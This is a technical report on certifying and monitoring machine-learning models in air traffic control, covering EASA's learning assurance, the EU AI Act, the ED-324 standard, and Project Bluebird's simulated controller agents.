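A simple calculation from the measured wind would provide a tighter limit. It gives 5.0 miles here, so the tool could reject any learned value below, say, 4.7. EASA's requirements include a comparison with a physics-based model, but only as part of testing, and the text still has a note that the real criteria "should be defined here". Running the comparison in live operation would need little computing power, but choosing the tolerance would be harder, because if it is too tight, the tool will reject the learned model's improvements on the formula.

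### Checks while the system runs

A runtime monitor checks during operation that inputs or outputs stay within stated limits. The simplest input check is a range check, which might reject a headwind of 300 knots or an airport code that doesn't exist. EUROCONTROL's software for the climb-rate network can replace an invalid input with an acceptable value. This keeps the system running but can hide a problem. If the software replaces an unknown aircraft type with a common one, the network returns a plausible climb rate for the wrong aircraft. The software should therefore log every replacement, and using BADA would be safer for unfamiliar types.

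Range checks test one input at a time, while out-of-distribution detection looks for combinations of inputs unlike the training data, such as a common aircraft type on a familiar runway in a wind that is rare there. COAST's coverage functions partly serve this purpose. De Petris and colleagues also describe a system that shortens wake separations when the weather allows. A separate model checks whether the training data included enough similar winds, and if it did not, the normal distances apply.

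Krastev requires the trajectory software to test each predicted rate against set criteria, switch to BADA if the rate fails, and raise an alarm if a prediction takes too long. The requirements themselves also need checking. They specify up to 100 predictions a second, but 300 million trajectories a day average almost 3,500 a second. The figures may still be compatible, because several copies of the program can run in parallel.

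### Comparing predictions with outcomes

These checks cannot show whether a plausible prediction was right. That requires recording each prediction and comparing it with what the aircraft did. De Petris and colleagues leave live monitoring out of their framework, and EASA notes that the proposed program for the final marker does not record operational data. EASA expects the company that builds COAST's models into a controller's tool to add this recording. A provider that buys such a tool should check that it has been added.

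For the climb-rate network, Krastev proposes counting reported and investigated incidents of incorrect output over 12 months. This would reveal a sudden failure that users notice, but would probably miss a slow decline, because users are unlikely to report sector forecasts that get slightly worse each month. Krastev's safety case also assumes that wrong predictions for several flights in a row "cannot occur", because testing would have revealed such a fault. That may be true of design faults present during testing, but not of a later change that affects many flights in the same way.

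An alarm threshold has to balance false alarms against missed ones. Suppose 1% of pairs are allowed to fall below the shortest reference time, and the provider checks pairs in batches of 1,000, so it expects ten such pairs per batch. An alarm at 20 would go off by chance about once in 300 batches, but if the true rate doubled to 2%, nearly half of the batches would not trigger it. With batches of 4,000 and an alarm at 60, the provider would miss a doubling only about 1% of the time.

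An airport with 500 such pairs a day collects 4,000 in eight days. But if an aircraft type lands there only twice a day, collecting even 1,000 pairs takes more than 16 months. Monitoring would be too slow to protect rare types, so the fallback has to protect them.

### When the operation changes

The pandemic cut European air traffic by more than half in 2020. Emptier aircraft are lighter and can climb faster, and controllers have fewer reasons to interrupt a climb when there is less traffic. A network trained on data from 2018 and 2019 would probably have predicted climb rates that were too low. A range check on the inputs would not have caught this, because the airports, airlines and aircraft types were all in the training data. The relation between these inputs and the climb rate had changed, and only comparing predicted with actual climb rates can detect that.

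EUROCONTROL's training data run to September 2020 and so include the change, but this may not have helped much. The network's inputs include the day of the year but not the year, so it cannot directly distinguish April 2019 from April 2020. Most April samples come from the two busy years, so the network would mainly have learned the climb rates of those years. The average error would hardly show the problem, because few test samples come from April 2020 either.

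A new aircraft type is easier to handle because it can be identified from the input from the first day. If no time-based minimum exists for the following aircraft's type, COAST's requirements call for the ordinary distance minimum.

Procedures usually change on a known date. In December 2024 NATS introduced "pairwise" separation at Heathrow, a new way of calculating the gap between arriving aircraft. An airport's records from before such a change would include few pairs of aircraft at the newly allowed gaps, so a model trained on them would have few examples to learn from. The provider can test the model against the new procedure beforehand instead of waiting for an alarm.

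Climb rates also depend on agreements between neighbouring control centres, such as a requirement that flights to a certain airport cross the boundary at a certain height. De Falco and Karaarslan (2024) trained a model to predict whether such a constraint will apply to a flight, and estimated how uncertain each prediction is. Modelling the constraints separately from aircraft performance could make drift easier to trace, because engineers would know which model to correct if an agreement changed.

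### Retraining and renewed approval

EUROCONTROL's prediction software can replace one trained model with another in a single operation, but producing the evidence for the new model takes much longer. Retraining changes the model's behaviour, so the old test results no longer apply. De Petris and colleagues recommend four independent datasets: one for the predictive models, one for the buffers, one for the coverage functions and fallback, and one for the final test. COAST uses three because it trains the predictive and buffer models on the same dataset.

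The engineers must also work out again where the new model is good enough to use. They should then run the old and new models on the same recent flights and examine the pairs of aircraft for which the new model gives a shorter distance, because a better average could hide a group of flights whose spacing has become less safe. De Petris and colleagues also check that small changes in the training data change the predictions only a little. If the predictions change a lot, each retraining will produce a noticeably different tool.

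In Europe the provider then has to assess the change and notify its authority, regardless of any additional rules EASA adopts for learned models. Until this is done, the provider can keep the old model, restrict it to conditions in which it still works, or use the fallback. For a few weeks, an old model with known faults may be safer than a new one without evidence. COAST requires more of this work because every airport needs its own models, and Cramet says that retraining at each one "remains a constraint".

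Unlike the old data, records collected once the tool is in use include aircraft that controllers spaced by its markers. If the markers were too cautious, the data will contain few examples of closer spacing that was still safe. If the markers set aircraft too close together, and controllers got used to adding a mile, the records may make the markers look safer than they are.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

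Suppose the marker is at three miles, the controller finds that too close and keeps the follower at five, and both aircraft land normally. A monitor that counts actual losses of separation will record a success, although the controller prevented the error from having any effect. A better method is to calculate from the follower's recorded speed how long it would have taken to cover the three miles. COAST's developers calculate the errors for training their buffer models in much the same way. But if the controller also told the follower to slow down, the recorded speed reflects that instruction, and nobody knows how fast the aircraft would otherwise have flown.

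Some of the most informative flights may be missing from COAST's data. Its data preparation starts by detecting each aircraft's landing time. If the gap becomes too small and the follower breaks off its approach, that approach has no landing time and would probably be left out. Providers should therefore count abandoned approaches separately and check how many came after a marker that was too close.

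Wakes are even harder to monitor, because they don't appear on a controller's radar. The time between aircraft is only a proxy for the strength of the wake, and the provider may learn of a wake encounter only if the crew reports it. Congestion forecasts, including those in the FAA's SMART system, are similarly hard to check, because if managers hold flights to avoid a predicted overload, nobody can observe whether the overload would have happened.

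The same problem affects the training data for climb rates. Controllers often stop a climb to keep an aircraft below crossing traffic, and the records then show level flight. A network trained on these records partly learns the controllers' habits. This is useful for traffic forecasts, since the habits affect when aircraft reach each sector, but it could be dangerous in a conflict alert. The network might predict that an aircraft will level off as earlier ones did, and the tool would then give no warning when a controller needs to stop the climb. Recording controllers' instructions alongside the predictions would help analysts find such cases, but they would still have to estimate what the aircraft would have done without the instructions.

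## European and American frameworks for approving machine learning

The usual software standards, which rely on tracing code to requirements, do little to help a European provider show that a learned spacing or climb-rate model is safe. Aviation Today (2021) reported that EASA had proposed "learning assurance", which shifts the evidence from the code to the data, the training and the testing of the trained model. EASA thought the hardest part would be guaranteeing that a model fitted to a sample of past data also performs well on new data. It has since written a 283-page concept paper and a first set of proposed specifications. The FAA has published a roadmap, and a joint industry committee is drafting a standard. Almost none of this work is binding on air traffic service providers yet.

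### Levels of AI and the evidence they need

EASA sorts AI systems into four levels according to the role that people play. The examples here are only illustrations.

| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | A model that sorts archived traffic records |
| 1 | Supports a person's analysis or decisions | A marker that shows a controller where the next arrival should be |
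| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A program that issues new take-off times while a flow manager watches and can cancel them |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A program that instructs aircraft in a sector without a controller |

In Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in March 2024, EASA varies the evidence it expects with the risk of each application, because the level does not measure danger. A Level 1 marker that is a mile too close can put a landing aircraft into a strong wake, whereas a Level 2 program that issues bad take-off times may only waste an hour.

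EASA also wants the evidence to depend on how far people rely on the output. If someone verifies a tool's output fully and independently, the tool itself may not need approval. Under this condition, a learned model could propose ground delay schedules while a separate program checks every slot against the capacity limits. Full verification is difficult, though, because that program cannot check whether the capacity forecast was right. A spacing marker would not qualify because controllers cannot independently check the distance it shows.

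### Stating the conditions and measuring the data

The developer next states the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the learned component should work. For a neural network that warns controllers of conflicts, this domain might include the flight levels, aircraft types, winds, climb rates, crossing angles and traffic density. The data must be complete, covering the whole domain, and representative, with conditions appearing about as often as in real traffic.

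Completeness is hard to achieve because the data must cover combinations of conditions. If the developer divides each of those six conditions into ten bands, there are a million combinations. If a million training examples fell into them at random, with every combination equally likely, about 37% of the combinations would have no example. Reducing that share to 0.1% would take about seven million examples. Real traffic is concentrated on a few routes and aircraft types, so the number needed would be much higher.

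The developer could also raise the coverage figure without improving the data, by using wider bands. With five bands per condition there are only 15,625 combinations, and a million random examples would almost certainly fill them all. A claim of "99% coverage" therefore means little unless the developer can justify the width of the bands, for example by showing that the model's errors hardly vary within them.

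Completeness can also conflict with representativeness. Suppose one pair of aircraft in 1,000 is heading for a conflict, and the engineers add simulated conflicts until these make up half the training data. The network then has plenty of conflicts to learn from, but the conflict probabilities it outputs are far too high for real traffic. An output of 90% corresponds to a real probability of about 0.9%, because the ratio of conflicts to safe pairs is about 1,000 times lower in real traffic than in the training data. The engineers can correct for this with a short formula if they know the true rate and the simulated conflicts resemble real ones.

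A model also has to be robust to small errors in its inputs. Engineers can test every combination of the highest and lowest likely error in each input, which takes 32 tests for a network with five inputs and about 10¹⁵ for one with 50. Even then, the tests would not cover errors in between. For small networks, the verifiers that researchers tried on the ACAS Xu networks can sometimes check the full range of errors.

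EASA set these goals before it had settled how developers should show they had met them. In Issue 02, it planned to complete its "anticipated means of compliance" with research results, particularly from the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project. The project worked on practical methods and tools for assessing whether data are complete and representative, and whether a model generalises and is robust. In its 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA still described these topics as "central to making AI assurance practicable".

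### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side descends from requirements to code, and the right side rises through tests of larger and larger parts of the system. Learning assurance adds a second V, which turns the drawing into a W. For the conflict network, the steps might be:

1. **Requirements.** The engineers specify that the network must miss no more than one conflict in 1,000 within its operational design domain.
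2. **Data.** They collect and label recorded encounters, and divide them into separate sets for training, tuning and final testing.
3. **Training.** They choose the type of network and fit its parameters, keeping a record of every setting.
4. **Verification of the trained model.** They measure its errors on the final test set and its robustness to small changes in the inputs. This is the middle peak of the W.
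5. **Implementation.** They convert the model into a program for the computer in the control centre.
6. **Verification of the deployed model.** They repeat the tests on that computer, with the rest of the tool attached.
7. **Independent checks.** Somebody else confirms that the data and the training met their own requirements, and then that the component meets the requirements from step 1.

The deployed model needs its own tests because converting a model can change its behaviour. To make a network smaller and faster, engineers often store each parameter less precisely. If the parameters lie between −1 and 1 and the computer stores each as one of 256 evenly spaced values, rounding can change a parameter by up to 0.004. A neuron that adds up 100 inputs, each no larger than 1, could then be wrong by 0.39. These errors usually mostly cancel, but a network whose output is close to a decision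 threshold may give a different answer.

The W supports a provider's safety case by letting an auditor trace a requirement to the data that represent it, the training run that used those data and the test that measured the result. However, a provider can follow every step correctly and still produce a poor model, so the safety case depends heavily on what the tests in steps 4 and 6 can establish.

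### What a generalisation guarantee says

A model generalises if it performs about as well on new data as on the data that engineers used to develop it. Statistical theory can put a limit on the difference. One of the simplest guarantees holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

**true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √[(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n]**

Here n is the number of independent examples, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong, and k is the number of bits needed to specify which of the possible models the engineers chose. The more models they could choose from, the more likely it is that one fits the examples by luck.

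With a million examples and δ at 5%, the guarantee allows these margins above the observed error rate, if each parameter takes up 32 bits:

| Model and data | k | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Any finished model, on fresh test data | 0 | 0.12 |
| Network with 13,000 parameters, on its training data | 416,000 | 38 |
| Network with 600,000 parameters, on its training data | 19.2 million | 258 |

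The smaller network is the size of one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Even if it made no errors in training, the guarantee would only limit its error rate to 38%, and reducing that margin to one percentage point would take 1.4 billion examples. The bound for the larger network exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The bounds are loose because they must hold for every network that training could have produced, including those that only memorise the examples. Researchers have derived tighter bounds that account for how training works, but these are often loose for large networks too.

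Fresh test data give a much better guarantee, because the engineers finalise the model before they see the results. Comparing several finished models on the same test set weakens the guarantee only a little. With 10,000 test examples, the margin of error is 1.2 percentage points for one model and 1.7 for the best of 20. Repeatedly adjusting a model in response to its test results weakens the guarantee much more, because nobody can then say how many models the engineers could have ended up with.

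The guarantee rests on two assumptions that often fail in air traffic. The first is that the examples are independent, but a million radar positions might come from only 5,000 flights. If all the positions from one flight carry the same information, there are effectively 5,000 examples, and the margin grows from 0.12 percentage points to 1.7. The second is that future traffic resembles the test data. If 5% of next year's flights are of a new kind, the model could be wrong about all of them, raising its error rate by as much as five percentage points.

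A more basic objection from critics of statistical assurance is that air traffic safety cases need failure rates far below anything that tests of a model can demonstrate. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 requires 30,000 independent tests without a failure, even with a better formula for rare errors, and 150 million with the general formula. The usual reply is that the model doesn't have to meet the accident rate alone, because controllers, monitors and conventional limits will stop many of its errors. This works only if those defences don't fail in the same situations as the model, which also needs evidence.

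### Explanations, people and the remaining risk

EASA separates the explanations that developers and investigators need from those that users need during operation. After an incident, investigators would want the conflict network's inputs, its output and the exact version in use, so they could rerun it and see which inputs mattered. A controller with two minutes to act has no use for those details and would benefit more from seeing the predicted distance between the aircraft, the time left and a warning if the wind data are missing.

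An explanation can be convincing even when the output is wrong. Software that highlights the most influential inputs might show that a warning depended on the climb rate, but not whether the network used the climb rate correctly. Explanations therefore help people find errors but don't replace measurements of how often errors occur.

In its 2026 paper, EASA warned that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". People can trust a system too much or too little, and they need training, alerts and a practical way to override it. If the conflict tool is wrong about one pair in 1,000 and a controller handles 200 pairs in a shift, the controller will meet an error about once a week, and it may look just like the correct answers. If a safety case relies on controllers catching such errors, it needs to include evidence of how often they do, for example from simulator tests with inserted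 errors.

The last part of EASA's framework, safety risk mitigation, deals with the risk that remains when nobody can fully explain or test a model. Examples include the limits on the distance displayed by the spacing tool and an automatic return to the older BADA climb rates.

EASA has also asked aviation professionals about their concerns about AI. They named limited performance, privacy, liability and security, and about two-thirds had reservations about at least one proposed use, according to Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*. The framework covers performance and security in detail. EASA's 2026 paper suggests that authorities ask who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, but it leaves the authorities to decide the answer.

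### What European law requires

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its requirements for high-risk systems, set out in Chapter III, Section 2, include risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. These requirements do not apply directly to products covered by certain sectoral laws, including part of civil aviation law. Under the Act as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), only a few articles apply to high-risk systems in those products.

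Article 108 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108*, amends six articles of the Basic Regulation, the EU's main law on aviation safety. The six articles concern airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. When the European Commission adopts rules under them on AI systems that are safety components, it must take into account the requirements of Section 2 of the AI Act. The 2026 regulation extended the same duty to seven more articles, listed in the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, including those that empower the Commission to make rules on air traffic controllers and their training.

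Article 108 of the EU AI Act has applied since 27 July 2026. It requires the Commission to ensure that the Act's requirements are "taken into account" in aviation rules, which leaves the Commission some freedom over how to adapt them. It places no new duty on a provider that introduces a learned model today. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, but that date is not a deadline for the aviation rules.

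The future rules will cover only AI that counts as a "safety component", a term the European Union redefined in 2026. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Systems used only for the non-safety aspects of efficiency or performance optimisation do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

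A conflict alert clearly qualifies. A program that allocates ground delay is harder to classify, because its supplier might describe it as an efficiency tool even though a faulty schedule could send too many aircraft into a sector. The provider already has to judge how dangerous that would be when it assigns the hazard a severity class, and it would be odd for the program's classification to contradict that judgement.

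### EASA's proposals and guidance

EASA is writing the aviation rules for AI in stages. Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, with guidance and ways to comply. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes it as EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI, aimed at systems that assist people (Level 1) or work in a team with them (Level 2).

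A second proposal would adapt the rules of each aviation domain. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* lists the regulations that EASA intends to amend, which for air traffic management include the rules on how providers assess changes, the two regulations on ground equipment, and the rules on controllers' licences. This proposal matters more to a provider than the first because it could determine what a safety case for a learned model must contain. It was due in 2026, but when EASA summarised its work for a conference in September 2026, it listed only the first proposal.

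| Document | Status in late 2026 | Effect on a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2017/373 | Binding | Must assess every change, including one that adds a learned model |
| Article 108 of the AI Act | Binding on the Commission | None until the Commission adopts new aviation rules |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | None yet, but it indicates what EASA is likely to expect |
| Second proposal, by domain | Planned | None |
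| Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance | May use it to prepare for approval |
| Concept Paper Issue 03 | Draft guidance | None; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |

Guidance can still become binding for a single product. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reported that the agency was already applying its first concept papers to certification projects through "special conditions", requirements it writes for one project when the general rules don't cover a new feature. However, EASA warns that following Issue 02 does not guarantee approval.

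Industry has helped write the proposals. The rulemaking group included Boeing, Thales, CAE and Amazon, as well as the FAA, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. These companies know what developers can realistically do, but some may also want to sell systems the rules will cover. The FAA's participation could help keep the European and American requirements compatible.

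### Where optimisation and language models fit

The rulemaking task builds on Issue 02, which covers only machine learning, including neural networks. According to EASA's announcement (2026), proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026, also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules or facts. Issue 03 also deals with Level 3 systems, where the human user may be remote or absent.

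The optimisation programs that assign delay may count as symbolic AI. EASA's 2023 roadmap listed search and optimisation among statistical approaches. By November 2025, Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* had moved them to "logic- and knowledge-based" approaches, another name for symbolic AI, and gave flow management as a use of optimisation. If the final rules keep this classification, a provider may need AI-specific evidence for a solver even though it has no training data and an independent program can check its schedules. The provision for tools with fully verified outputs would then be especially useful.

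Language models fit less easily. EASA classes them as "hybrid AI", its term for combinations of different approaches, although a language model on its own is a neural network trained on data. In Issue 02 EASA planned to cover hybrid AI in later editions, but when it announced Issue 03 it mentioned only the other two techniques. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that language models were still a research topic at EASA's AI conference in September 2026. A provider using one for a safety-related task can apply the general principles, but will have to work out details for itself, such as what "complete" data means for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

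### The joint industry standard

EASA expects industry standards to supply much of the practical detail. The main one, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, covers both aircraft and ground systems for air traffic. SAE International, an American standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, set up a joint committee in 2019. The committee began with a statement of concerns about what existing standards lacked, which SAE International published as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021).

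The slides for SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describe the seventh draft, which applies learning assurance to a "machine learning constituent", meaning one or more models and the data processing they need to run. For the conflict network, this would include the code that turns radar tracks into inputs. Treating the network and this code as one unit makes sense, because even a good network designed for speeds in feet per second will give wrong answers if the code supplies them in knots. Existing standards continue to apply to the rest of the system.

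The first edition covers only supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, and only models that do not change in service. Developers cannot use it if the hazard analysis requires a stricter assurance level than AL3, the third strictest of the six levels for ground software. The climb-rate and spacing models meet the first two conditions, since engineers fit them to recorded outcomes and then freeze them. Networks that choose collision avoidance advisories would probably need a stricter level than AL3, and reinforcement learning will not be covered before a second edition.

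The committee says these limits guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. That seems reasonable for a first edition, but it leaves developers without a standard where an error would be most serious. A developer with a strong safety case for a more critical use will still have to negotiate its own terms with the regulator.

The committee's slides also say that a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, yet they define safety in machine learning as performance at set thresholds, with some errors accepted. These statements are compatible if "correct" means within the permitted error rate. A conflict network that is allowed to miss one conflict in 1,000 is then correct if it misses 0.8 per 1,000, even though each miss is still a hazard. The hard part of the safety case is justifying the limit of one in 1,000, which belongs in the hazard analysis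 of the whole system, not in the standard.

EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European half of the committee, describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software. This hardly fits the models in the draft, because a frozen network is as deterministic as the British flight-plan program, apart from differences in rounding. The difficulty with both is that they may fail on inputs nobody has tried.

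The draft received about 1,800 comments in an SAE ballot that ended in April 2025, and the committee's target for publication has since moved from June to 31 December 2026. The draft leaves out human factors and information security, although both affect whether a model is safe in use. EUROCAE plans separate reports on these topics, also for the end of 2026. The worked examples are not due until June 2027, so early users will have to interpret the standard without them.

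### The FAA's roadmap and its own traffic systems

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which engineers freeze after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. Evidence gathered before deployment still describes a frozen model in use, but it goes out of date whenever a learning model changes. If a conflict tool updated itself every night, showing that each new version had an error rate below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 error-free tests a night, or about 11 million a year. The provider would also need a rule for what to do the next morning if a test failed.

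The ED-324 draft avoids this problem by excluding models that change in service. The distinction between frozen models and those that keep learning is less clear in practice, because a provider that retrains a frozen model every few months needs many of the same processes and tools as one whose model learns continuously.

The roadmap sets out principles and planned work but no approval requirements, so it cannot be used to decide whether a learned model is safe enough for the FAA's own traffic systems, even where its principles would be relevant. The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs air traffic control, introduces new systems under the agency's safety management procedures, and another part of the FAA oversees the organization. In Europe an outside authority can review such changes, but none does in the United States. Outsiders can therefore judge the evidence for a learned model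 only if the FAA publishes it.

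## Learned controllers tested in simulated airspace

Project Bluebird, a British research partnership, is testing software agents that do a controller's job of watching a sector and telling each aircraft when to turn, climb or descend. The partners are NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They have published detailed results, including failures. In those results, the agents direct only simulated aircraft inside a "digital twin", a simulation that uses a real system's data to reproduce that system. The two agents with exam results follow written rules or optimise a plan. The partners have also trained agents by trial and error, and the twin relies on a learned model of how aircraft fly.

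### The digital twin

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a copy of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages. It has 32 basic sectors and draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. A user chooses one or more sectors for an agent to control, and the twin replays recorded flights everywhere else. When an aircraft comes under the agent's control, the twin simulates its flight instead of replaying it. The agent can give most of the usual instructions, such as a heading, a new level or a change of speed. A simple pilot model responds after a delay and can be set to misunderstand instructions. The agent sees a wind forecast but not the wind that moves the aircraft.

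Replayed aircraft cannot react to the agent. If the agent hands over a flight at an awkward height, the recorded traffic in the next sector will not move out of the way unless a person is controlling that sector in the simulation.

Two aircraft of the same type seldom climb or descend alike, because their weights, crews and airline procedures differ. The twin reproduces this variation in four steps:

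1. From past flights of one type, the model learns how speed, thrust and drag vary with height.
2. It describes each flight's curves as an average curve plus a few standard patterns of deviation, each with its own weight.
3. It learns which combinations of weights tend to occur together.
4. For each simulated flight it draws a combination at random, and the energy equations of EUROCONTROL's BADA model turn the resulting curves into a climb or descent.

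The equations rule out physically impossible climbs. The random draw gives the agent both slow and fast climbs, so it can't succeed by memorising a single path.

### How closely simulated aircraft match real ones

Pepper and colleagues tested the model on descents by the Boeing 737-800, the commonest type in this airspace. Descents are the hardest phase to predict because they depend heavily on local procedures. Over one week of traffic from July 2019, they compared the model's single most likely prediction with standard BADA:

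| Average error in descent | Twin | BADA | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed (knots) | 16.8 | 23.0 | 27% |
| Rate of descent (feet per minute) | 566 | 1,009 | 44% |

This is a large improvement, but an error of 566 feet per minute is still substantial. If it persisted in one direction, the predicted altitude would be off by 1,000 feet, the whole vertical separation minimum, in less than two minutes.

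The random version is meant instead to produce the right spread of flights. The cumulative distributions of real and simulated times to reach the bottom of the descent differed by at most 15.8 percentage points. For example, half of the real flights might have finished descending by a time when about two-thirds of the simulated ones had. Pepper and colleagues judge by eye that the agreement is good, and note that regulators have not yet set a threshold for such measures.

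In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set out the evidence needed to assure the twin for its intended use, but they do not yet claim to have assured it. Their argument covers accuracy and realism and leaves safety for later. The twin also has known gaps. It simplifies the busy lower airspace around London's airports, and it doesn't use live radar to detect that a particular aircraft is climbing slowly that day.

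### Rules and optimisation

Hawk is the rule-based agent. Its developers interviewed controllers and instructors and wrote their methods into a decision tree. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens routes and gets aircraft to their cruising levels sooner. Hawk plans only one instruction ahead.

Falcon optimises aircraft plans, each represented as a series of waypoints and flight levels. It starts with the most efficient plan for a newly arrived flight, finds the aircraft that this plan would affect and those that they would affect in turn, and optimises all their plans together. It uses an evolutionary method, which tries many random variations, keeps the better ones and samples the next batch around them. Unlike the integer programmes that assign ground delay, this method gives no lower bound on the optimum.

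### Sitting the trainees' exam

New controllers at NATS spend five months on a basic course, which includes about 30 practice exercises on a simulator. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) rebuilt these exercises and the exams in the twin. They hid the exams from the agents' developers, as the college hides them from trainees. Each agent controls three half-hour exam exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Instructors watch and write a report on each exercise, and a certified assessor then grades every competency as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. An agent must be graded satisfactory in every competency to pass.

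The agents take a reduced exam. It does not test radio technique, because they send instructions as data. The levels at which they must hand over aircraft are fixed in advance, so "coordination" means meeting those agreed conditions.

| Agent and exam date | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
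| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk's second result as close to a pass. Hawk met all but one of the criteria, but the one it missed was safety, and this is only the first simulator exam on the way to a licence. Both rounds also appear to have used the same three exercises, and the developers had revised Hawk in response to the assessor's comments on the first round, so the second was not a completely fresh test.

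Neither agent let any aircraft lose separation. They failed on safety because the college also requires trainees to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. Suppose one aircraft is cruising at 30,000 feet and another, climbing through 26,000, will cross its path in four minutes. At 1,500 feet per minute, the second aircraft will be at 32,000 feet by then, safely above the first. An agent that relies on this prediction can clear it to climb all the way. But if the aircraft climbs at only 1,000 feet per minute, it will be at exactly 30,000 feet when the paths cross. A controller would clear it to 29,000 feet and allow the rest of the climb once the two had passed. For Hawk, the assessor recorded one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

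In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade association of air navigation providers, Richard Cannon of NATS gives a different reason for one agent's failure. The team had to make the agent plan less far ahead so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. Cannon blames processing power and considers the design sound. The agent was probably Falcon, since Hawk makes no long plans to shorten. But controllers also have to decide in real time, so the right version to grade is the one that can keep up.

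Exam grades are useful only if examiners agree, so Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently score 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. This agreement is well above chance but only moderate, which is a good reason for an assessor to review several reports. Instructors were as consistent about the agents as about the trainees.

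The exercises also had to run in the twin as they do on the college's simulator. Instructors accepted errors of up to 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet per aircraft, half the separation minimum. Errors in opposite directions could therefore change the gap between two aircraft by the full minimum. Average errors were about a quarter of a mile or less and under 50 feet. The team checked the few aircraft outside the limits by hand.

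### What working controllers thought

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, November 2026) reports what controllers said while watching the project's two agents at work. The controllers could see which other aircraft an agent treated as relevant to each flight and, for Falcon, its full plans. These displays helped them diagnose the agents' mistakes. For example, Hawk treated a fast aircraft catching up with a slower one as a problem when the difference in speed was only 12 knots. At that rate the follower gains one mile every five minutes, so there was plenty of time. Hawk also kept another aircraft on a heading long after a controller would have let it resume its own route.

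Controllers found Falcon harder to follow because it showed plans for every aircraft at once. They often judged that both agents fell short of good controlling, and they grew steadily more negative when they saw an agent repeat a mistake. Transparency could therefore lower trust as well as raise it, and it should lower trust in a poor agent. The findings are preliminary and rest on controllers' comments. The study did not measure whether the displays helped anyone catch a dangerous instruction in time.

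### Learning to control by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in a simulator and gradually favours those that earn more reward. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, trained such agents in the twin. Their setup for keeping two aircraft apart shows the three ingredients:

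- **State**, what the agent knows: for each aircraft, the turns needed towards its next two waypoints, its distance from the route's centreline and the time since its last instruction, plus the direction and distance from one aircraft to the other.
- **Actions**, what it can do every six seconds: make a small change of heading, or nothing.
- **Reward**, the score it tries to maximise: this includes a penalty for each instruction, because every call takes up the pilot's time and the radio frequency.

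In an invented example of a complete reward, an agent loses 0.01 points for each mile off the route, 0.1 for each instruction and 10 for each step spent within five miles of the other aircraft. During training, a second network, the critic, estimates the expected score from each state. If an action leads to a better score than this estimate, training makes the agent more likely to choose that action in similar states.

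The discount factor sets how much weight an agent gives to future rewards. With six-second steps, a conflict five minutes away is 50 steps ahead. A factor of 0.99 per step leaves its penalty with 61% of its weight, but a factor of 0.9 leaves only 0.5%, so the agent would hardly learn to act before the conflict was close.

An agent learns more easily when each action is a small change, but the resulting instructions are irritating to fly. It might order three left turns of 10 degrees in a row, where a controller would say "turn left 30 degrees" once. "Action stacking" merges such a series into one instruction after training. On route-following, an agent with five actions and stacking performed about as well as one trained with 37 actions, and it gave far fewer instructions than a version without stacking.

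This is progress on radio traffic more than on safety. The simulated sector never held more than two aircraft, and they flew at the same level whenever the agent had to keep them apart. Climbs and descents came in separate exercises with a single aircraft. Traffic density matters because two aircraft form one pair that could come into conflict, while 20 form 190. A loss-of-separation rate also needs a baseline. If 2% of simulated pairs would lose separation with no controller, an agent that reduces this to 1% has prevented only half of the losses.

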